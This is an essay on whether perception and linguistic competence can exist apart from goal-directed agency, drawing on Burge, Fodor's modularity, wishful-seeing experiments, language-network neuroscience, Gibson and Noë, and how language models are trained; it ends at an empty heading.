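# Can perception and language competence be separated from goal-directed agency?

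## What is being separated from what

In people, perception and language normally occur together with the pursuit of goals. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether perception and language could exist without goals. The answer matters in practice to AI developers, because they build systems that handle images and sentences and can choose, up to a point, how much those systems do on their own initiative.

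The describer is a hypothetical system that takes a photograph and a question and returns a correct answer in ordinary English, such as that the mug is behind the laptop or that the child is about to drop the ice cream. It never asks for a sharper picture. It does nothing between requests, and nothing in it registers a loss if no more photographs arrive. Anyone who has used a chatbot may think that such a system more or less exists already. A theorist who ties perception to action can reply that the describer gives correct answers without seeing or understanding anything, and more correct answers will not change that theorist's mind. Much of the disagreement depends on what "perception", "understanding" and "goal" mean.

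### Perception and linguistic competence

The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that a photographer perceives things but an amoeba, though it responds to light, does not. According to a review of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, perception begins with perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent a thing or a property as the same while the stimulation changes a great deal. For example, a sheet of paper looks white both at noon and under a lamp, and a plate looks round even from the side. The light on the retina is never enough to determine what caused it, because a small object nearby and a large one far off can cast the same image. A perceptual state therefore represents the world as being one of several ways it might be, and it can be wrong. We can also call a thermostat's reading "mistaken", but that doesn't help explain what the thermostat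 does.

Burge also denies that accuracy is a kind of usefulness. An animal whose predator alarm goes off too often misrepresents its surroundings, even though the false alarms might benefit it, for example by making it stronger and more agile. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Burge says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". He also says that the kinds of physical property animals dealt with in eating, mating and navigating, before any of them could perceive, help narrow down what perception can be about. On this account, goals play no part in the standard for perceptual success, but a history of action helps determine what perception is about. The describer has no such history, so it would presumably have to rely on that of the people who took and captioned the photographs.

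Perception here means only a capacity to represent one's surroundings in a way that can be accurate or mistaken. Action-based theorists would include more, but a definition that gave action a role would settle by definition whether perception can be separated from agency.

The standard distinction for language comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), which separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who changes plan and abandons a sentence halfway has made an error of performance but may know the grammar perfectly. Chomsky's theory concerns an ideal speaker-listener who is unaffected by memory limits, distraction, and shifts of attention and interest. On this view, a grammar describes what a speaker knows, not how anyone produces or understands a sentence.

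Chomsky's idealisation of linguistic competence leaves out wants and plans from the start. This supports separability less than it may seem to. It shows that a linguist can describe knowledge of a language without mentioning goals, but not that a system could have that knowledge without having goals.

### Goals, and three things that resemble them

Goal-directed agency means choosing actions because of their expected effect on something the system is organised to bring about. A chess program does this when it picks moves for their expected effect on its chances of winning, whereas a river reaches the sea without choosing its course for that reason. The describer's answers have effects, since people act on them, but it does not select its words for those effects. On Burge's broader notion of agency, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism is enough, so very simple animals count as agents.

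A motivational architecture is the set of parts that determine what counts as better or worse for a system and that start and sustain action accordingly. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), an essay comparing brains with AI agents, outlines the one in vertebrates. Loops through the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus help choose among competing actions, while other systems broadcast signals, such as reward prediction errors, that tune motivation and exploration across much of the brain. The describer has no such architecture, and the motivation that starts it working belongs to the person who sends the photograph.

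When people argue over whether perception needs "action", they may mean goals, bodily movement, control over sensory input, or attention. These can vary separately. A train passenger moves through a landscape and gets information about speed and distance from the flow of the scene past the window, but does not steer. Someone flicking through television channels hardly moves but has a great deal of control over what appears. If an experimenter guides two volunteers' arms along the same path, one may doze while the other pays close attention, even though their movement and control are the same. A person lying still in the dark, planning a trip, has goals with almost no movement or input.

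These differences affect how the evidence should be interpreted. An experiment which finds that people learn less when somebody else moves them has compared self-produced movement with imposed movement, and unless the experimenter kept track of attention, differences in attention may explain the result. Concluding that learning depends on goals requires a further premise. Enactive theorists, who hold that perceiving is a skilled activity of the whole creature, argue that a learner needs some standard of success, such as whether the hand reached the cup, because otherwise there would be nothing to learn from. That may be true, but the movement data do not establish it, so it needs a separate defence.

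### Three senses of "separable"

Constitutive separability is about whether a capacity could exist without goals at all. In the interview with Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, Burge explains that one thing constitutively depends on another when it depends on it for being what it is. A banknote depends in this way on the bank that issued it, so a perfect copy from a garage printer is not a banknote. Nobody disputes that action is useful to perception, since turning round changes what one sees. Action-based theories make the stronger claim that perception constitutively depends on action, or on the capacity for it. They reject the view that movement matters to perception only as a way of changing the input, which the philosopher Susan Hurley named the "Input-Output Picture", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015).

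A capacity is developmentally separable from goals if a system could acquire it without having goals. A child might need to want things from people in order to learn to talk. Chomsky distinguished two roles that such experience could play. It could determine what the child learns, as hearing Portuguese leads a child to learn Portuguese, or it could only set the learning mechanism going, without affecting what is learned. He thought it would not be surprising if children had to use language in real-life situations to learn it normally, but he denied that this alone would show that those situations shape the grammar. If goals only set the learning going, a system without goals might still learn language if something else could set it going.

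A capacity is operationally separable from goals if it keeps working once the goals are gone. Suppose a brain injury takes away a woman's drive to do anything, but she still recognises her daughter and understands what the doctor says. Her perception and comprehension would then be operationally separable from her goals. This would fit well with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea of modules, which are specialised mental systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that modules run automatically and are unaffected by what the person wants.

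Answering the question in one sense can leave it open in the others. A mason needs a wooden frame to build a stone arch, but the arch stands after the mason removes the frame. Similarly, the woman in the example might never have learned to talk if she had always been as she is now. The reverse is also possible. Engineers could train a language system without using goals at any stage, then install it in a robot whose control program runs it only when pursuing a target. The language system would then stop running if the targets were removed, even though it didn't need any to learn.

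If a capacity cannot exist without present goals, then no system can acquire or keep it without them. A single agreed case of perception in something that has no goals would therefore refute the strongest constitutive claim. Agreed cases are hard to find, because a defender of the claim can say that the thing does not really perceive, or that it still has some unnoticed goals. On a milder constitutive claim, past goals are enough, just as a banknote is still a banknote after its bank has closed. A patient who lost their goals but still perceives would not count against this milder claim, but a system that perceives and never had goals would.

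One can also hold, as the philosopher Jesse Prinz does, that action has a large causal role in perception but is not part of what perception is. Alva Noë argues in *Action in Perception* that visual experience depends on dispositions to move. In a review of the book, Prinz (2006) objects to seven lines of Noë's evidence and concludes that the relation between vision and action is causal.

Writers on perceptual learning have borrowed a related classification from work on social cognition to describe the role of self-produced movement. Movement is contextual if it changes how the learning goes (faster, say, or more reliably) without deciding whether it happens, enabling if the learning cannot happen without it, and constitutive if it is an inextricable part of the learning itself. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Richard Held and his colleagues had people wear prisms that displaced everything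 they saw. Those who walked about adjusted to the prisms, and those whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not. Held took movement to be enabling. Other laboratories had trouble repeating results of this kind, and some found that people adapted without moving at all. By the late 1970s most researchers had settled on something close to the contextual view, and enactive theorists have since argued for both the enabling and constitutive views.

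This classification grades how strong a dependence is, while the three senses of separability specify whether the dependence concerns a capacity's existence, its acquisition, or its continued operation. The two schemes can therefore be combined. If goals are enabling for learning, the capacity is developmentally inseparable from them, but if they are only contextual, it is separable, though learning may be slower without them. The word "constitutive" can cause confusion because it appears in both schemes, and activity might be constitutive of perceptual learning without being part of the capacity that is learned. Chomsky interpreted Held's experiments in roughly this way, suggesting that voluntary movement may be a prerequisite for developing a concept of visual space without determining what that concept is like.

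### How developers make a language model

Language models complicate this because they acquire their abilities in an order that no animal follows. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training changes these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or piece of a word. The training program then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, models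 process billions or trillions of examples this way over weeks or months.

Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives some parts of the input more weight than others. The mechanism is arithmetic, and its definition doesn't refer to a goal, although the word "attention" suggests interest or effort.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write five more questions, as in an exam paper. Its training is a clear case of passive learning, meaning learning from data that the learner's own actions did not help to produce, because the model's predictions do not change the next line of the training text. However, people with goals wrote that text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* emphasizes that human writing already records the results of successful control, including solutions, conventions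 and corrected mistakes. If a base model has linguistic competence, it acquired that competence without pursuing any goals, though the text it learned from exists only because people pursued theirs.

Post-training is what developers do to a base model after its initial training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training it on examples selected for a purpose, such as well-answered questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scores may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, a check that the answer is correct. The learning is no longer passive, because the model's own output now supplies the data. The score is called a "reward", but it is a number in a calculation, and whether a model trained this way has goals is a separate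 question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is in use. The passively trained base model therefore accounts for a shrinking part of what people encounter in a finished product.

A tool AI supplies information for people to act on, while an agent AI selects and carries out actions itself. The same trained model can be used as either, since the only difference may be whether its output goes to a person's screen or to a program that executes it.

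### The main positions

The table compares the main positions on the three senses. The last row covers active inference, a theory that the brain uses both perception and action to bring its input into line with its expectations, and that goals are a kind of expectation. Some entries are inferences from a position's principles, because its defenders did not always put the question in these terms.

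| Position | Could the capacity exist without goals? | Could a system acquire it without them? | Would it keep running once they are gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular view (Fodor) | Yes | Largely: the environment triggers development along a built-in course | Yes: modules run whatever their owner wants |
| Burge, on perception | In part: accuracy is its own standard, but a history of action helps fix the subject matter | Open for the individual; the ancestors' dealings with the world still count | Probably: the processing is automatic |
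| Enactive view | No, if skilled action always involves goals | No: the learner must act and have a standard of success | Not without the practical skills, though the body may be still |
| Active inference | Disputed | Not in brains, where predictions arise because they improve control | Doubtful in brains, where predictions last only as long as they help control |

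## The modular view of perception and language

On the modular view, goals lie outside perception and language. Fodor (1983), who gave the view its standard form in *The Modularity of Mind*, divided the mind into three kinds of part. The sense organs turn light and sound into signals. Input systems infer the probable causes of those signals, such as a jug behind a cup, or someone saying that the train has gone. Central systems compare these results with everything else the person knows, and form beliefs and plans. Fodor argued that input systems, unlike central systems, are modules. They operate without drawing on the person's wants and plans, which belong to the central systems.

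### What makes an input system a module

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Fodor's nine marks of a module. A module deals with one kind of subject matter, works fast, and runs whether or not the person wants it to. The person is unaware of its intermediate steps. It has little or no access to information held elsewhere in the mind, a property Fodor called informational encapsulation. Its output is fairly simple ("dog" or "chair", but not "proton"). It has its own brain circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic timetable. *Modularity in cognition* points out that Fodor thought modularity comes in degrees and no single mark was strictly necessary, though he later treated encapsulation as essential.

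To explain encapsulation, Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compared perception with a reflex and with a game of chess. People blink when an old friend jabs a finger towards their eye, even if they are certain that the friend would never hurt them. The blink doesn't depend on what they believe or want, whereas a chess move depends on what the player expects the opponent to do and whether the player is trying to win, lose or just fool around. Chess also involves inference, unlike a blink. Fodor thought that perception involves inference too but, like a blink, is unaffected by most of what a person believes and wants.

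Fodor argues for this combination by elimination. The light on the retina never determines what caused it, so the visual system must add some information of its own. This rules out a system with no background information, but leaves open whether vision can draw on everything the person knows or only on a limited private store, such as facts about how solid objects project onto the retina. He complained that earlier psychologists had shown only that vision needs some background information, and had then assumed that it could use everything the person knows.

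Visual illusions suggest that beliefs and desires do not always affect perception. The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length, one with ordinary arrowheads at its ends and the other with the arrowheads reversed, so that the fins splay outwards. The line with splayed fins looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both lines with a ruler. Fodor added that very much wanting the illusion to go away doesn't remove it either. He concluded only that at least some perceptual processes are insensitive to at least some of a person's beliefs and desires. He also thought this insensitivity made good biological sense, since "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals". In *Fodor, Bruner and Beyond* (Hagoort and Gaudenzi, 2025), the neuroscientist Peter Hagoort gives the example of a lion in the bedroom, which nobody expects but a person needs to see if it is there.

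Encapsulation helps to explain some of the other marks of a module. A system that has no access to a person's wishes will run regardless of them, and a system that draws on little information can be fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some of the figures on speed that Fodor relied on. When people had to spot a picture matching a description in a rapid series, they were right 70% of the time with 125 milliseconds per picture and 96% of the time with 167. People who repeat speech as they hear it can lag only about 250 milliseconds behind, or roughly one syllable.

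Fodor grouped language with vision, even though people do not learn to see in the way they learn French, because understanding a sentence, like seeing a cup, means working back from a signal to its cause. The listener's language system uses the sounds and a stored grammar to work out which sentence the speaker meant to utter. This process is also automatic, in that English speakers cannot hear clearly spoken English as mere noise. The comparison with vision fits listening much better than speaking. A 1985 commentary on Fodor's book pointed out that language is both an input and an output system, and that Fodor had concentrated on input. Speakers choose what to say, often for its effect on somebody, so the case for separating language from goals is strongest for comprehension.

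In Fodor's account, central systems determine what a person believes. They are not encapsulated, because settling what to believe can draw on anything the person knows, just as a fact about plants might in principle bear on a theory in astronomy. Fodor was pessimistic about explaining these systems. The describer, the hypothetical system that answers questions about photographs, would need more than Fodor's modules. A visual module might identify a child and ice cream, and a language module might parse the question, but saying that the child is about to drop the ice cream takes general knowledge about children and melting. Fodor put that kind of thinking in the same central systems as planning and decision-making. Although he gave reasons for separating seeing and parsing from goals, he gave none for separating general understanding from them.

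### Impenetrability, and the illusion in other cultures

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a narrower claim, that the early stages of vision are cognitively impenetrable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beliefs and desires penetrate a perceptual process if they affect it directly and in a way that makes sense given their content. For example, a student who wants to pass an exam might stay up all night and see double in the morning. The desire has affected the student's vision without penetrating it, because seeing double has nothing to do with what the student wanted.

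Every encapsulated system is impenetrable, but an impenetrable system can still draw on other senses, in which case it isn't encapsulated. In the McGurk effect, when people watch a mouth say "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba", they hear "da". In the double flash illusion, one flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes. Critics of modularity cite such effects, and the double flash is hard to explain as the work of a single specialised system. However, these effects provide little evidence that perception depends on goals, because goals can't influence an impenetrable system even if hearing and vision share information freely.

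Language is more exposed to outside information. If an experimenter replaces the first sound of a word with a cough, listeners hear "wheel" when the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" when it mentions an orange. The neurologist David Caplan, in a commentary printed with Fodor's précis, suggested that context can only make one guess more reasonable than another. On that view, language looks encapsulated because little general knowledge bears on which syllable someone has just spoken, and no special barrier keeps knowledge out. If Caplan is right, modularity is a weaker thesis than Fodor supposed. Even so, the listeners were using what they knew about axles and oranges, and nothing suggests that their hopes affected which word they heard.

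Researchers dispute whether experience affects susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion. Studies published in the 1960s reported that adults in Western societies were more susceptible than adults elsewhere, and that some hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari were nearly immune. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability of the Visual Input System*, argued that experience over many years can shape how people see the lines, but accepted that this did not show that an adult's present beliefs can. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone (2025), in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?*, doubt even the cultural difference. They point out that several other animal species are subject to the illusion, that a version of it works by touch, and that children born blind have experienced it soon after surgery gave them sight. Both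 papers address the effect of long experience, such as growing up among carpentered corners, which is a separate question from whether wanting a line to look longer can make it look longer.

### Do people see what they want to see?

Some psychologists think desires do affect perception. In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman asked children to judge the size of coins, and found that poor children overestimated the size of the larger coins more than richer children did. This study began the "New Look", the school that Fodor was attacking. The social psychologists Emily Balcetis and David Dunning revived the idea in *See What You Want to See* (2006). They told volunteers that a computer would assign them either orange juice or an unpleasant health drink, depending on whether it showed a letter or a number. The computer then briefly displayed a figure that could be read as either "B" or "13".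 Volunteers tended to report whichever reading would get them the juice. In *Wishful Seeing* (2010) the same researchers reported that people judge things they want to be closer, such as a bottle of water when they are thirsty. People who threw a beanbag at money they could win also tended to throw it short, as if the money were nearer than it was.

The psychologists Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, examined many studies of this kind and described six ways they can go wrong. One is failing to test cases where a real perceptual effect should disappear. Researchers had found that people who recall doing something unethical rate the room as darker on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with patches of grey. If guilt made everything look darker, it would darken the patches too, and the two effects would cancel out. The difference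 remained, so guilt was probably not changing how bright things looked.

Another problem is that people may report a judgement when the experimenter wants to know how something looks. In one experiment, people who threw a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who threw a light one. In a follow-up, other researchers told people to go only by how far away the target looked, and the effect disappeared. Volunteers may also guess what a study is about. People wearing a heavy backpack judge hills to be steeper, but not when the experimenter gives them a convincing unrelated reason for wearing it.

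The other three problems involve the images, attention and memory. Researchers matched photographs of Black and white faces for average brightness, but the shading still differed, and people judged the Black face darker even when blurring kept them from noticing any difference in race. Golfers who putt well say the hole looks bigger, but that may just be because they pay more attention to it, and things tend to look larger when people attend to them. In other studies, people recognised very briefly shown moral words more easily than other words. Words about fashion had the same advantage over unrelated words, which suggests that related words prime one another in memory.

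Some of these criticisms apply to Balcetis and Dunning's experiments. Someone who glimpses both "B" and "13" can report whichever one brings the reward, and someone throwing at money may throw cautiously. The beanbag result is harder to dismiss than a verbal estimate, but a throw still doesn't establish how far away the money looked.

In *Perception, As You Make It*, Vinson, Abney and colleagues (2017) objected that Firestone and Scholl treated vision as if it operated free of context. The signatories included Karl Friston, the main author of active inference, and the philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Anthony Chemero, who defend action-based views, so part of the disagreement was about what perception is. Other modular theorists have since allowed that thought can affect perception within strict limits. Firestone and Scholl's checklist of possible errors also cannot show that desires never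 affect what people see.

A later experiment avoids several of the problems. Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues (2019), in *Neurocomputational Mechanisms Underlying Motivated Seeing*, showed volunteers in a brain scanner images that blended a face with a scene, and asked which was stronger. The volunteers had a financial reason to hope for one or the other, but would earn most by answering accurately. Their answers leaned towards what they hoped for, and so did activity in the visual areas that respond selectively to faces or scenes. In a statistical model, part of the bias came from how the volunteers chose a response and part from how they processed the image. Attention may explain the second part, since a person hoping for a face may look for face-like features. But attention that acts so far into the visual system is not much like deciding where to point one's eyes.

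It seems likely, then, that wanting something can slightly bias how people interpret an ambiguous image, and much less likely that it changes how a clear one looks. But even a large effect would matter less for separability than the intensity of this debate suggests. Wishful seeing would show that goals can interfere with human perception, but to show that perception depends on goals, one would have to find that it fails or never develops without them.

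### The language network and global aphasia

The best recent evidence that language has its own brain areas comes from the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues. Earlier brain-scanning studies often found that language and other demanding tasks activated the same areas, especially Broca's area in the left frontal lobe. But those studies usually averaged scans from many people, and because the exact position of each area varies from person to person, averaging can make neighbouring areas appear to overlap.

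Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011), in *Functional Specificity for High-Level Linguistic Processing in the Human Brain*, located the language areas separately in each volunteer by finding places that responded more strongly when the person read sentences than when the person read lists of nonsense words. Those places showed little or no response to arithmetic, memory tasks, tasks that required people to suppress a tempting wrong response, or music. Fedorenko's group later found that Broca's area contains a language-selective part beside a part that responds to difficult tasks of many kinds. A 2022 atlas of the language network drew on scans of more than 800 people.

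A different kind of evidence comes from people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all ability to produce or understand language, usually after a large stroke. In *Language and Thought Are Not the Same Thing*, Fedorenko and Varley (2016) review evidence that some of these people can still add and subtract, solve logic problems, work out what another person is thinking, and find their way around. In an earlier study, *Agrammatic but Numerate*, Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. The men had great difficulty with grammar but could still calculate, even when the answer depended on the order of the numbers or on brackets.

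This is strong evidence that language is distinct from much of the rest of thought, but it does not show that language could exist without agency. People with global aphasia still want things and make plans, so they show only that agency can survive without language. Patients who lose their motivation and still understand speech would be more relevant. The scans are also more relevant than the aphasia cases, because the language areas do not respond much to tasks that require people to keep a goal in mind. But every volunteer had goals while reading the sentences, such as following the instructions. A network could be specialised for language and still need motivation from elsewhere in the brain to keep it running.

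Casto, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), including Fedorenko, argue in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* that the language network's own processing is limited. They hypothesize that to understand a story deeply, the brain must pass information from this network to other regions, which handle perception, movement, memory and models of the situation described. This resembles Fodor's division between a language module and central systems. If they are right, the part of language with the best evidence for a separate mechanism may fall well short of what most people would call understanding.

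### What a module may owe to goals

A module that is unaffected by an animal's present desires may still exist because it served the desires or needs of earlier animals. Fodor made this point about perception, which he thought was built to detect what is nearby and available "for eating or being eaten by". He expected such a system to produce false alarms so as not to miss a predator, and slower central systems to correct the mistakes. How many false alarms are worth tolerating depends on how harmful it is to miss a predator compared with running away from a shadow. The animal's interests may therefore have helped set its visual system's sensitivity, even though its present desires can't change it.

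A module may also owe its existence to what its owner wanted, as the example of reading shows. Children are not born with a reading system and usually need years of encouragement and effort to acquire one. Yet skilled readers cannot look at a familiar word without reading it. In the Stroop task, they are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word "green" is printed in red. Fodor thought modules develop on a largely built-in timetable, which reading does not, but reading does become automatic in the way he described. That a system now runs regardless of what its owner wants is therefore weak evidence that it could have developed without those wants.

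For these reasons, encapsulation supports operational separability much better than developmental or constitutive separability, and even its support for operational separability is incomplete. A module could ignore the content of a person's goals and still depend on the person having some, just as a car engine runs the same way wherever the driver is going but needs someone to fill the tank.

### Could a predictive brain have modules?

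Predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its input and correcting its errors, seems incompatible with modules. In the hierarchy it describes, lower levels handle fine details such as edges, higher levels handle more abstract matters, and each level receives its starting assumptions from the level above. The philosopher Andy Clark concluded that the line between perception and thought becomes fuzzy and may disappear. If so, goals at the top of the hierarchy might influence everything below them.

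Zoe Drayson's *Modularity and the Predictive Mind* argues that using the same kind of computation at every level does not rule out separate systems. Fodor also thought that perception and thought used the same kind of computation, but he distinguished them by the information each could access. A network that looks continuous at the level of individual connections can still contain distinct systems, which become visible when we look at what its larger parts do.

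Drayson's other argument is that probabilistic influence need not carry through a whole chain of levels. Even if level 10 influences level 9, level 9 influences level 8, and so on down, level 10 may not influence level 1. Similarly, today's weather affects tomorrow's, but the weather on a particular day a century ago probably makes no difference to whether it rains this afternoon. If each level passed on half of the influence it received, for example, about a five-hundredth of level 10's influence would reach level 1. Early visual processing could therefore be isolated from abstract thought in practice, even with no barrier between them. Drayson accepts that such modules would be looser than Fodor's. Their boundaries could shift and overlap, and influence from the top would be very unlikely to reach the bottom but not impossible.

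In *Predictive Architectures Cannot Be Modular*, Cermeño-Aínsa (2024) replies that this underestimates how much of perception depends on top-down predictions. If most of it does, and purely bottom-up perception rarely occurs outside the laboratory, then perception and thought are continuous at every scale of description. Modules would then be only a convenient way of describing what the brain does. He also thinks that the idea of a module explains much less once it is loosened to let information leak between modules.

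Drayson has the stronger argument about influence in general, because Cermeño-Aínsa's reply shows that predictions from nearby levels matter, but not that predictions from remote levels do. If Drayson is right, the distance between levels would protect early vision from a passing wish for orange juice. It would not protect early vision from goals that were already present at every level, as they may be in versions of the theory that treat goals as a kind of expectation, because their influence would not have to travel down from the top.

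## The action-based view of perception

In Fodor's account of the mind, perception brings information in, action carries decisions out, and thought goes on in between. Susan Hurley named this the Input-Output Picture and also called it the "classical sandwich", with perception and action as the bread and thought as the filling. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, points out that anyone who accepts this picture must allow, at least in principle, that a creature could have one of the three without the others. Moving about would then help a person see without being part of seeing, just as carrying a camera up a hill affects what a photograph shows without being part of the photograph.

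Action-based theorists reply that perceiving is something an animal does, so nothing could perceive without some connection to action. They disagree about whether that connection is movement, practical knowledge of movement, or the needs of a living thing. These views have very different consequences for whether perception requires goals.

### Hurley's case against the sandwich

In the sandwich model, signals run one way, from the senses through thought to the muscles. Part of Hurley's criticism is that they run in loops, and that experience depends on how the outgoing and incoming signals are related. For example, when people with paralysed eye muscles try to look to the right, the whole scene seems to jump to the right, although the image on the retina has not changed.

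A common explanation for why the scene looks still when the eyes move is that the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a healthy eye that turns 10 degrees to the right, which shifts the image 10 degrees the other way. The copied command (+10) and the shift (−10) add up to zero, so the scene looks still. If the eye is paralysed, the command is still +10 but the shift is 0, and the brain attributes the difference to movement in the world. The cancelling can't be exact, because people fail to notice the scene moving during an eye movement by up to 30% of the eye movement's size. Even so, the same image can look different depending on what the person was trying to do.

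Hurley did not think such loops were enough to show that perception requires agency. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* reconstructs her separate argument from the unity of consciousness. Someone who sees a red pencil while hearing the rain has both experiences from a single point of view. Kant suggested that experiences belong to one point of view because the person having them can think about each of them, and thinking is something a person does. Hurley agreed that unity depends on agency, but according to *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, she rejected Kant's version for two reasons. Many animals presumably have a single point of view without being able to make judgements. And the thought that the pencil and the rain go together would itself have to be joined to the other experiences. She looked instead to the control of movement to explain this unity, and concluded that a perceiver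 must be capable of intentional action.

This argument is about conscious perception from a unified point of view, which it would tie quite closely to agency because intentional action involves goals. The describer may have no point of view, but it could still represent the mug as behind the laptop and be right or wrong about that, which is all that perception means here.

### Affordances

The psychologist James Gibson had already attacked the idea that perception starts from a still image. Fodor argued that vision involves inference because the image on the retina is ambiguous. Gibson argued that animals don't see from a single fixed point. As an animal walks forward, the scene moves past it in a pattern that depends on how far away things are. If a rock hides a bush as the animal passes, walking back brings the bush into view again, so the animal can tell that the bush was hidden and not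 destroyed. Gibson concluded that a moving animal can perceive the layout of its surroundings directly, without inference.

*The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of Gibson's 1979 book on vision, defines an affordance as what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface affords standing if it is roughly level and flat, and large and firm enough for the particular animal. A pond will support a water bug but not a dog. If the surface is also at knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult, it affords sitting. An adult can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one. Gibson thought that people ordinarily see what they can do with an object, and pick out its shape or colour as a separate quality only when they have a reason to, such as a psychologist asking them to.

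People are good at judging affordances. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment in which William Warren asked people whether they could climb stairs of various heights. They judged correctly, and their answers varied with their leg length. Later studies found that people soon adjust these judgements when their abilities change, and that young children can judge what other people can do.

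The finding about children suggests that perceiving an affordance doesn't require wanting to use it, or even being able to. A girl may see that her father can reach the biscuits and she can't. Affordances depend on the animal's body and abilities, so a stool affords sitting whether or not anyone is tired. Gibson thought that an animal's needs influence which affordances it notices, but they do this by directing its attention, which someone else could direct instead. The describer could work out from a photograph and a leg measurement whether a flight of stairs was climbable. Gibson would object that this is calculation, not perception, but his objection would rest on his claim that perception is direct, not on anything about goals.

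### How a tomato looks whole

*A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) argues for the stronger claim that seeing consists in exploring the world with a practical grasp of sensorimotor contingencies, the lawful ways in which sensory input changes as the perceiver moves. When the eyes turn, the image on the retina shifts and distorts, and when the body moves forward, the image expands. Blinking interrupts sight but not hearing, while turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other. On this sensorimotor theory, seeing differs from hearing because different laws govern the two kinds of exploration, not because different nerves are involved.

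Other contingencies depend on the object. A tomato on a table sends light to the eye only from its front, yet it looks like a whole tomato. Noë (2006), in *Experience of the world in time*, first rules out two explanations. The viewer does not see the back, because it is out of sight. Nor does the viewer merely believe that the back is there, as someone might believe there is money in a closed purse. The tomato looks solid, whereas the purse doesn't look full.

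Noë's own explanation is that the viewer understands in practice how the view would change with movement. A step to the left would reveal more of the tomato's left side and hide some of its right, and turning the tomato would have a similar effect. If it were only a hollow half-tomato, its edge would soon show. The viewer doesn't need to put any of this into words or picture the back in advance. According to Noë, the back is present in experience because the viewer knows how to bring it into view, and the sense of a whole tomato consists in having that access.

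On this account, a person can see without moving. Noë (2008), in *Précis of Action In Perception*, accepts that people can see something in a flash too short for any movement. He holds that seeing requires only an understanding of how movement changes what the senses receive, not an ability to use sight to guide one's actions.

One difficulty for the action-based view is that a soprano's long-held high note comes to sound as if it has been going on for a long time. The philosopher Andy Clark objected that nobody can have access to the earlier part of the note, because it is over. Noë replied that a note, unlike a tomato, does not exist all at once. The listener hears the present sound as the continuation of something, and has access to the singer, who is still holding the note. This describes the experience fairly, but it relies mostly on a grasp of how notes unfold, which seems to have little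 to do with the listener's own movements. If a grasp of patterns is enough to explain hearing the note, something similar might be enough to explain seeing the tomato.

Fodor's modules also offer a rival explanation. A visual system could use shading, the difference between the two eyes' images, and built-in assumptions about solid objects to represent the tomato as round, including its back. In *Vision, Action, and Make-Perceive* (2008), Robert Briscoe argues that Noë confuses an object's apparent shape with the flat outline it projects. A tilted coin projects an ellipse, but it looks like a round coin with one edge further away. If depth is already part of how things look, the viewer does not need knowledge of movement to get from a flat appearance to a solid object.

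### Goggles, and seeing through the skin

The best evidence for sensorimotor theory comes from people whose sensory input has started to change in unfamiliar ways. Kohler's volunteers wore prism goggles that altered how the scene shifted when they moved. One reported that walls suddenly slanted, the road arched like a wave and a truck began to bend. Noë calls this partial blindness and attributes it to a loss of sensorimotor understanding, since the light reaching the eyes was still sharp and full of information. But the volunteer evidently still saw the walls and the truck, though inaccurately. Noë's other example is people born with cataracts who could make little sense of what they saw after surgery. He concedes that years without clear images may have stunted their visual systems, which would explain their difficulty without appeal to movement.

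In other experiments, blind people wore a video camera wired to a grid of vibrating points on their skin. At first they felt only the vibrations. After practice, many reported objects laid out in front of them, and some learned to bat a ball. In the early experiments, this happened only if they controlled the camera themselves. Hurley and Noë took this to show that the wearers had to learn the laws linking movement to sensory input. Another explanation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people who don't know how the camera is moving cannot tell what the changing pattern on their skin means. If so, they need information about the camera's movement but may not need to produce that movement themselves.

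### Whose purpose?

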